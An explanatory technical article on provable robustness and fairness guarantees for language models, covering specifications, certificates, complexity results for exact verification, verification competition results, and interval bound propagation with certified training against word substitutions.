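# Scaling provable fairness and robustness guarantees to large language models

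## What a provable guarantee about a language model says

A provable guarantee about a language model is a mathematical result about how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. It holds for every input in a stated set, or with a stated probability over a stated distribution of inputs. Most of the work concerns two properties, robustness and fairness. Robustness means that harmless changes to a text don't change the model's answer. Fairness has many definitions, and the one best suited to proof requires that the answer stay the same when the text mentions a different demographic group.

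Researchers developed the methods on image classifiers and then applied them to small text classifiers, but the size of modern language models became an obstacle. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) expected methods that use a network's weights to work badly at that size, and recommended methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs. They also noted that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which most existing methods did not account for.

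### A film review and its variants

A sentiment classifier can label a film review positive or negative. If a review has 20 words and a thesaurus lists five synonyms for each, every position has six options, including the original word. The choices are independent, so the review has 6^20 variants, or about 3.7 × 10^15. A computer that classified a thousand of them per second would need about 116,000 years. Real reviews are longer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) counted the variants of IMDB film reviews under its own substitution lists and found a median of 10^31 and a maximum of 10^271.

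Testing a random sample of variants tends to miss the ones that change the prediction. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that, for about 91% of the texts examined, more than 90% of random word swaps left the prediction unchanged, yet almost every text had rare variants nearby that did change it. If one in a billion variants of the 20-word review flips its label, there are 3.7 million such variants, but a tester who tries a million random variants has a 99.9% chance of seeing none of them. An attacker who searches deliberately is more likely to find one. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that changed its label for the review "this is art paying homage to art" from positive to negative when "graffiti" replaced "art".

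### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers) whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, whose number is the model's depth. Inside a layer, self-attention mixes information between positions. It scores how relevant each token is to each other token, converts the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and uses these to take a weighted average of the vectors. The layer then multiplies each vector by large matrices of learned numbers, with a simple nonlinear function in between. The learned numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and a network with this design is called a transformer.

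A classifier computes one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. A generative model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, samples the next token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A forward pass is one run of the model on one input.

### Specifications and certificates

Anyone who wants to prove something about the classifier needs a specification, the precise statement to prove. It names a set or distribution of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) writes the two halves as a precondition and a postcondition, and one of its examples is a positive review that should stay positive when "enjoyable" takes the place of "delightful". For robustness, the input half is the perturbation set S(x), which contains all the altered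 versions of the input x that the guarantee covers. The 20-word review has a perturbation set of 6^20 members. If f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, robustness at x is the statement

f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in S(x).

The value of the guarantee depends on the choice of S. A thesaurus contains no misspellings, so a guarantee built on one doesn't cover misspelled reviews. If a list allows "graffiti" to replace "art", the guarantee requires the same label for two sentences that a reader might judge differently. The textbook's author is among those who consider writing the specification harder than verifying it.

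Verification methods mostly work with the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the next best class. The formula holds if the margin stays above zero everywhere in the perturbation set S(x). *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), therefore treats verification as the problem of finding the smallest margin over that set. Computing this minimum exactly has been proved to be hard, so most methods compute a provable lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, it is a certificate, a computed result that establishes the specification for the given model. If the true minimum is 0.4 but the computed bound is −0.3, the classifier is robust on this review but the method cannot prove it.

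A method is sound if it never declares a false specification to be true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the specification holds. The lower-bound method is sound and incomplete, and its failures to certify are no evidence against the model. (Certification also has an administrative meaning, an auditor's attestation that a product meets a standard. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, use the word that way, and their audit criteria come from the literature and interviews with 14 experts. No theorem is involved.)

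A classifier that labels every text "positive" satisfies the robustness formula for every review but is useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified as robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports a certified accuracy of 49% against small perturbations on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, for a classifier that was right on 67% of the unaltered images. Some of the correctly classified images without a certificate have a small perturbation that fools the classifier, while for others the method merely failed to prove that none exists. The two percentages don't show how many images fall into each group.

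A deterministic guarantee holds with certainty, given the model's weights and the stated arithmetic. But computers round, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the network as it runs on a particular chip. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that rounds down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is done first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks that detect how the machine does its arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested.

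A statistical guarantee comes from random samples and can be wrong with a small stated probability. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 variants of the film review uniformly at random and the label never changes. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of all variants change the label. The 95% describes the reliability of the sampling, and the 0.3% describes the model. This guarantee may be enough for an operator with well-meaning users, but 0.3% of the perturbation set is still about 11 trillion variants, so it provides little assurance against an attacker. A deterministic guarantee can also concern a probability, if someone computes bounds on that probability without sampling.

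### Fairness as a kind of robustness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, examined a classifier that detects toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%. Their definition of counterfactual fairness rules this out. Let f(x) now be the classifier's score, let S(x) contain the versions of x with one identity term swapped for another, and choose a tolerance ε. The classifier is fair if

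|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for all x and all x′ in S(x).

If f outputs a label and ε is zero, then for any single x this is the robustness formula with a different perturbation set. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) shows the connection with a sentence about a waiter. The label must stay the same when "qualms" replaces "problems" (robustness) or when "waitress" replaces "waiter" (fairness). For generative models, the corresponding inputs are counterfactual prompts, which differ only in the demographic group they mention.

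The sets of counterfactuals are much smaller, though. Garg and colleagues worked with 50 identity terms, so a sentence that contains one of them has at most 49 counterfactuals, and 50 forward passes are enough to check it. Proving the guarantee "for all x" is harder. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) distinguishes local fairness, which concerns one input or its surroundings, from global fairness, which covers the whole input space. It cites an earlier attempt to verify global fairness for 25 classifiers, in which the verifier proved 19 unfair and none fair, and left 6 undecided.

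Swapping terms can also change how toxic a sentence is. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a specification should not require equal toxicity scores for the pair. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and propose leaving them out of S(x), which again leaves the decision to whoever writes the specification.

Group fairness does not fit the formula at all. One version, equalized odds, requires a classifier to have the same rates of true and false positives in each group:

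P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1,

where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the correct label and A the group. There is no x′ here. The statement is about averages over a population, and proving it takes some knowledge of that population; the tools that verify group fairness assume a probabilistic model of it, as *CertiFair* (2022) observes. Nor does either property imply the other. Garg and colleagues imagine two groups that people discuss in entirely different contexts. A classifier could give identical output on every counterfactual pair and still be right only in the contexts where the first group comes up.

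Pruksachatkun and colleagues found something similar in practice when they measured how far toxicity classifiers were from equalized odds, with 0 as perfect equality. An ordinarily trained network scored 0.508, and training it for certified robustness to synonym swaps lowered the score to 0.184. Adding gender swaps to the perturbation set raised it to 0.237. The researchers suspect this happened because the word list had no terms for sexual orientation or non-binary gender. On a second task, predicting occupations from biographies, adding gender swaps helped, reducing the gap in true positive rates from 0.127 to 0.104. Certified robustness to word swaps can therefore accompany better group fairness without guaranteeing it.

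### What the guarantee is about

In the formulas above, f may be the model itself or a system built around it. Cohen and colleagues prove their result for a smoothed classifier, which answers by majority vote of a base model over randomly altered copies of the input. An operator who skips the vote and runs the base model alone has no guarantee. A guarantee that depends on a filter is likewise lost when the filter is removed, and Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that anyone who holds the weights can remove it.

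Other guarantees concern the model's internal representations, the vectors between input and output. A proof might show that every vector in some region leads to the same label. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, warn of an "embedding gap", in which very few of the vectors in such a region usually correspond to any sentence, and those sentences may not have the intended meaning. A proof about vectors therefore needs a further argument before it applies to texts. In their example, the region is meant to contain rephrasings of a user's question about whether they are talking to a human. When they asked a language model for rephrasings, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question.

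A guarantee about a generative model naturally concerns the distribution of its answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. A specification can require that answers free of private data have a total probability of at least 0.99. Wadhwa and colleagues compute deterministic bounds on such totals. They note that earlier neural-network verifiers assume that each input has one fixed output.

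### What a forward pass costs

A forward pass performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations in total. This estimate goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A model with 7 billion parameters processing 100 tokens performs 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 100 = 1.4 × 10^12 operations. Running the same model on all 6^20 variants of the film review, at one token per word, would take about 10^27 operations. A processor that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 32,000 years.

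The estimate leaves out two terms. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds 2 × depth × text length × width for attention, and 2 × vocabulary × width for the final scores. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a text of 100 tokens, these come to 26 million and 262 million operations per token, compared with 14 billion for the main term. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, attention dominates only once the number of tokens in the text exceeds eight times the model's width, or about 33,000 tokens in this example. For models that send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters, the guide counts only the parameters in use.

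The computation needed for a guarantee grows with model size at a rate that depends on the method. Doubling a model's depth doubles its parameters, and doubling its width roughly quadruples them. Li and colleagues list the growth rates for methods on plain layered networks. The fastest bounds to compute take time proportional to depth × width², as a forward pass does. Tighter bounds take time proportional to depth × width³, so doubling the width makes them take eight times as long, and exact methods can take time exponential in depth × width. Methods that sample need one forward pass per sample, whatever the network's internal structure, so 10,000 samples of the 100-token text take 1.4 × 10^16 operations on the 7-billion-parameter model.

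Text length and vocabulary size make a guarantee hardest to prove when it concerns the model's answers. A model with the 50,257-token vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,257. Wadhwa and colleagues measure the computation needed for verification in forward passes, which do not depend on the hardware.

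## What complexity theory proves about exact verification

The case that exact verification is hard begins with networks whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers the problem of deciding, given such a network and a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any input satisfies them all. To verify robustness, one writes constraints that describe a violation, meaning an input in the permitted region for which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If no such input exists, the network is robust in that region.

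Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

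### A logical formula written as a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A formula consists of clauses with three alternatives each, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

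Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not X" as 1 − x, and a clause with alternatives a, b and c as

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c).

This is 1 if at least one of the three alternatives is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the clauses, and the output constraint requires a total of 3. If X1 and X2 are true and the others false, every clause gives 1 and the total is 3. If only X1 is true, the third clause gives 0 and the total is 2. An algorithm that could always determine whether some input reaches 3 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

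There is a catch, because the inputs are real numbers. Setting them all to 1/2 gives a total of 3 for any three-clause formula, so the network needs extra neurons that rule out everything except 0 and 1. The ones in *Reluplex* let other values through. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with neurons that compute

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2.

For every input x, the constraints now require this expression to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

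Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the proof of a "yes" answer, without showing that it can be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active (passing their input through) and which are inactive (returning 0). Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and known algorithms solve the remaining problem in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

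### Splitting on undecided neurons

A complete verifier searches through such lists using a method called branch and bound. It first uses bound propagation, which computes a range for every neuron layer by layer. If the input to a ReLU is certainly positive or certainly negative, its state is settled. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one for each state. It computes new bounds in each case, closes the case if the margin is provably positive, and splits on another undecided neuron if not.

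Suppose the margin is max(0, x) − x + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1. The first term is at least 0 and the second is at least −1, so bounding them separately shows only that the margin is at least −0.5, which doesn't prove that it is positive. Splitting the ReLU into two cases does prove it. If x is at least 0, the first two terms cancel and the margin is exactly 0.5. If x is negative, the margin is 0.5 − x, which is more than 0.5.

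With n undecided neurons there can be 2^n cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 2 × 10^90 for 300. The search is much shorter when bounds settle cases early. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved that 41 of the networks satisfied one property, in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

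The size of the input region also affected verification time. Around one test point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1, on the same network. Although newer verifiers process up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), their worst-case running time is still exponential.

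### Transformers and texts of any length

Unlike the input to a ReLU network, a text can have any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how this affects the verification of transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return a value, as a classifier does, rather than generating text. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether, for a given encoder T, there is any text w with T(w) = 1.

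Checking many specifications reduces to this question. Suppose, for example, that an encoder should accept a message only if every key is directly followed by a value. The encoder violates this specification exactly when it accepts a message that breaks the rule.

Their first theorem is that the problem is undecidable for one class of encoders, so no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them, however long it runs. The class allows embeddings that contain each position's number i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The encoders use "hardmax" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions, and the scores may pass through a small ReLU network. The theorem holds for exact arithmetic, and also if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

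The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Given some types of tile and rules about which may be neighbours, can one fill a triangle of some size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting and ending with prescribed tiles? No algorithm can decide this for every set of rules. A text can list the tiles row by row, and an encoder can check the list:

- The sums in the embeddings are 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on, which are the positions where new rows begin. Two layers use them to work out each tile's row and column.
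- A third layer looks up each tile's neighbours and checks the rules. If rows are numbered from 0, a tile in row i has its neighbour in the next row exactly i + 1 places later in the text.
- A fourth layer collects the results, and the encoder outputs 1 only if every check succeeded.

An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore solve the puzzle.

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, say b, so only 2^b values exist. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is then decidable. The argument is easiest for position embeddings that repeat periodically, as they commonly do in practice. With so few values, attention can make only a limited number of distinctions, so a very long text must contain a stretch that one can cut out without changing the output. Therefore, if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size.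 An algorithm could try every text up to that length, although there are doubly exponentially many.

This puts the problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in exponential time. If the encoder still uses fixed-width arithmetic but may use arbitrary position embeddings, the problem is also NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. Mathematicians have proved unconditionally that no polynomial-time algorithm solves a NEXPTIME-hard problem. Sälzer and colleagues have no matching hardness proof for periodic embeddings.

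Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable, whatever the arithmetic. For classes that include the encoders of the first theorem, it is then NP-complete if time is measured against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if time is measured against the number of digits in the limit. (A limit of 1,000,000 tokens has only seven digits.)

### Does this rule out verifying large models?

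The theorems rule out some things one might hope for, but the undecidability results do not apply directly to deployed models. They depend on texts of unlimited length and on numerical precision that grows with text length, whereas a deployed model has fixed-width arithmetic and a maximum text length. Sälzer and colleagues also leave open whether their undecidability and hardness results carry over to ordinary transformers, which use softmax and so spread attention over all positions.

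These objections apply less to the hardness theorems, but the theorems concern the worst case over a class of networks. They are not limited to artificial networks, since Sälzer and Lange show that hardness requires only three values for the weights and biases (one negative, one positive and zero), a condition that practical networks easily meet. Even so, a particular trained model that meets this condition, with a particular specification, is a single instance and may be easy or hard to verify.

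The theorems also concern only exact answers. A sound method that may return "unknown" can run in polynomial time, but it must then leave some true specifications unproved, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. Whether this matters depends on which specifications are left unproved. A developer can also choose a network that is easier to verify. For example, Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however much the rest of the network grows. A statistical guarantee differs from exact verification because it concerns the share of variants that change the label.

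### What competition verifiers solve

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, shows how well complete verification works in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before, when eight teams took part, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, and solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

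The winner's results on six of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
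| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first row contains the kind of network that the NP-completeness proof uses. The largest formulas have 100 variables, and their networks have up to 700 ReLUs, yet four tools solved all 100 instances. On ACAS Xu, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time.

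A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved all the VGGNet16 instances, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. It left 77 of the 200 transformer instances unsolved, although the transformers have just two or three layers. That share is high partly because the benchmark's designers had removed instances that a basic method could already prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence because the designers had also removed most instances with counterexamples, so false proofs would seldom be detected. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong results or missing counterexamples.

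Training a network for certification doesn't remove the difficulty either. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 instances from six image classifiers trained for certification, as part of another benchmark. About 5% remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Widening the network raised the unsolved share from 6.6% to 14.3% for one architecture, but made no difference when the same architecture was trained against larger perturbations.

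safeNLP is the only main-track benchmark that deals with text, and its classifiers are tiny. They receive 30 numbers that summarise a sentence, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces those numbers. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of VGGNet16 and contains the attention layers that already cause trouble at 76,000 parameters. It may also not fit in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard verifiers must hold the weights and the coefficients of their bounds on a single graphics processor, whose memory they identify as the practical limit.

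## Interval bounds for classifiers that face word substitutions

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of any form of bound propagation. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and takes about as long as two forward passes. In 2019 two groups used it to train some of the first text classifiers with certificates against altered words. Jia and colleagues worked on film reviews and sentence pairs, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, worked on reviews and news articles. Casadio and colleagues put the size of these networks at about 100,000 parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters is about 70,000 times as large.

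Interval bounds are still in use. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify classifiers against substitutions from the same kind of synonym list, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) notes that most successful certification methods for text rely on intervals.

### From a list of synonyms to a certificate

Jia and colleagues allow an attacker to replace any number of words in a review. The substitutes for each word are up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. At test time, a language model removes substitutes that make the text implausible.

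Giving all neighbouring words the same embedding would make a classifier robust to substitutions between them, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Each word's neighbours have other neighbours, which would have to share the embedding too. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of their 50,000 words would end up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

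They instead enclose the embeddings of a word and its substitutes in a box. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among these words to the largest. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 2), "great" has (2, 3) and "fine" has (1, 1). The box then covers 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and 1 to 3 in the second.

The next step is to pass the box through a linear layer y = Wx + b. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to 0. If x lies between the limits l and u, then y lies between

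l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The upper limit combines positive weights with the largest inputs and negative weights with the smallest. For a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂, the box above gives a lower limit of 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and an upper limit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The three words produce 0, 1 and 1. The interval is wider because the box contains points, such as (2, 1), that are not the embedding of any word.

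A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both limits, turning [−1, 3] into [0, 3]. Jia and colleagues added rules for the operations in attention and in recurrent networks. For example, the smallest and largest possible products of two uncertain numbers are among the four products of their limits. At the last layer, the verifier compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than all of these, the text is certified against every combination of substitutes.

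A box is larger than necessary if the attacker may change only a few words, because it allows every word to change at once. When the limit is δ changes, Huang and colleagues therefore start from a shape whose corners are the original text and each text with a single change, with that change multiplied by δ. This shape contains every permitted text. With δ = 2, for instance, a text with two changes is the midpoint between the corner that doubles the first change and the corner that doubles the second. The researchers run all the corners through the first layer, record the smallest and largest value of each neuron, and use ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

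### Training on the worst case

Interval bounds are of little use on a normally trained network. Huang and colleagues used perturbation sets small enough to test every variant of each sentence. Their normally trained word-level classifier was right on all variants of 69.8% of test sentences, but interval bounds failed to verify most sentences.

Certified training solves much of this problem by making the bounds part of the training objective. A network normally learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. Jia and colleagues minimise

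(1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over the box),

where κ is between 0 and 1. The second term falls if the network becomes less sensitive to substitutions or if the intervals become tighter, so training encourages both.

The boxes start at zero size and grow during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. The network also learns a transformation of the word embeddings, and the method draws the boxes after applying it, so training can move substitutes closer together. Without this step, certified accuracy on the development data never exceeded 52.2%.

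Jia and colleagues tested three designs on IMDB reviews. A bag-of-words model averages the word vectors, a convolutional network first combines neighbouring words, and an LSTM reads the text word by word and updates a memory. They also compared a bag-of-words model with an attention-based model on SNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack in the table searches for harmful substitutions but can miss some, so the true share of robustly correct texts lies between the two columns.

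| Dataset and model | Training | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, bag of words | Certified | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |
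| SNLI, attention | Certified | 73.7% | 72.4% |

For the certified convolutional network, the bounds leave less than one percentage point of uncertainty. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

The advantage of certified training over other defences depends on the number of variants. Huang and colleagues compared it with adversarial training, in which the network trains on harmful variants that a search algorithm finds. In their test with up to three typing errors per sentence, the adversarially trained classifier was right on 74.9% of sentences under attack. Testing every variant reduced this to 25.8%, because it found harmful typing errors that the search had missed, such as "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times". The certified classifier scored 73.1% on both tests. The gap was much smaller with up to three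 synonym swaps, which produced at most 5,136 variants per sentence, compared with 1.4 million for typing errors. When every variant was tested, the certified classifier scored 76.5% and the adversarially trained one 74.6%.

Training with interval bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. For Jia and colleagues, accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for a convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for a bag-of-words model on SNLI. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. The classifiers of Huang and colleagues lost about 2 to 6 percentage points compared with normal training, but they faced at most three changes per text.

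Making the certified convolutional network deeper or wider did not recover the lost accuracy. The original network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, and the larger versions also fitted them poorly. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

Certified training can also reward a network for relying on words that the attacker cannot change. To reduce this incentive, Jia and colleagues deleted all words outside their 50,000-word vocabulary, since those words have no substitutes. But 24,389 words in the vocabulary have none either, so the incentive probably remains to some extent.

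### Why depth defeats intervals

Intervals discard the relationships between neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range over [−1, 1]. A first layer computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and both results lie in [−2, 2]. A second layer adds them: z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as independent and returns [−4, 4]. That would require both to equal 2 at once, which is impossible, because y₁ = 2 needs x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 needs x₂ = −1.

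If the second layer also computes y₁ − y₂, which equals 2x₂, its two outputs are the original inputs doubled, and the pair of layers can be repeated. Each repetition doubles the true range but quadruples the computed interval, so their ratio doubles. After 24 layers, or 12 pairs, the true range is [−4,096, 4,096] and the computed interval is about [−16.8 million, 16.8 million], which is 2^12 = 4,096 times too wide. A margin would have to be very large to stay positive under such bounds.

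This example is purely linear, so multiplying the matrices together first would give the exact answer. Real networks have nonlinear functions between the layers, so their matrices can't be combined this way. Tighter methods express each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, which preserves the cancellation but needs more memory.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a similar effect when they replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of some image classifiers. The final bounds changed by 2.5 to 5.6 with four layers of 256 neurons, and by 750 to 792 with six layers.

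Depth loosens interval bounds because they miss the cancellation between positive and negative weights. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study networks that read a text token by token and update a memory, so that every token acts like another layer. They prove that intervals lose no precision from one linear update to the next if all the weights in the update are nonnegative. With mixed signs, intervals can grow without limit even though the effect of earlier inputs on the network fades. In one of their examples, a disturbance of size ε at every step never moves the memory by more than about 4.7ε, but the interval's radius is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1) after t steps, which is about 200 million times ε after 100 tokens.

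Some recent architectures avoid the problem in this part of the computation. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, multiplies every number in its memory by a separate nonnegative factor at each update, so the updates themselves add no excess. But the network computes those factors from the text, and in the models that Xie and Alanwar trained normally, the intervals for the factors were already loose.

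The available evidence for transformers is discouraging. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a transformer with about 110 million parameters, and obtained no usable certificate because the intervals became too wide. It attributes this to the intervals growing exponentially with depth. Casadio and colleagues likewise put the practical limit at roughly 10 layers. Computing the bounds would still be feasible for a much larger model, but they would prove nothing. Certificates by voting avoid this problem because they use only the model's outputs.

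### Boxes and real sentences

The box around "good", "great" and "fine" contains many vectors that match no word. This makes the certificate harder to obtain, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the box also contains every allowed substitute. We can't be sure of the same coverage when a region is supposed to represent all sentences with a certain meaning, because nobody can list those sentences and check that they are inside.

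Casadio and colleagues used two sets of questions that a chatbot should recognise: 3,400 ways of asking whether it is a robot, and 989 medical queries. As in the safeNLP benchmark, the verifier examined only a small classifier, which receives each question as a vector of 30 numbers. They drew a region around each question and measured the share of regions that the verifier could prove safe. They then altered the questions with typing errors, word changes and, for the medical queries, rewritten sentences, and counted how many of the new versions fell inside any region.

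| Region around each question | Regions proved (robot / medical) | New versions inside a region (robot / medical) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube extending 0.005 each way | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube extending 0.05 each way | 0% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box fitted around altered versions | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have the best verification results, but only 10 of the 11,209 altered medical queries fell inside one, so those proofs cover almost nothing that a user might type. The fitted boxes do better because they extend in the directions that real alterations move the vector. For the robot questions, they have nearly the same average volume as the larger cubes, yet they contain more of the altered questions and are easier to verify.

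The last column counts all regions, including those the verifier did not prove. A complete verifier and adversarial training on the fitted boxes raised the proved shares in the bottom row to 45.12% and 82.24%. In a later experiment with rephrasings from a chatbot model, Casadio and colleagues counted only proved regions, and the best classifier's regions contained 21.65% of the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the altered medical queries. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the test versions were made by applying the same kinds of alteration to the same questions used to fit the boxes. A user's own wording may fall outside the boxes.

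A region can also contain sentences that do not belong there. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error, and found it in at most 3 of the 3,400 robot regions and in none of the medical ones. One misplaced sentence was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?". They counted only misplaced sentences among those they generated, so the true number may be higher.

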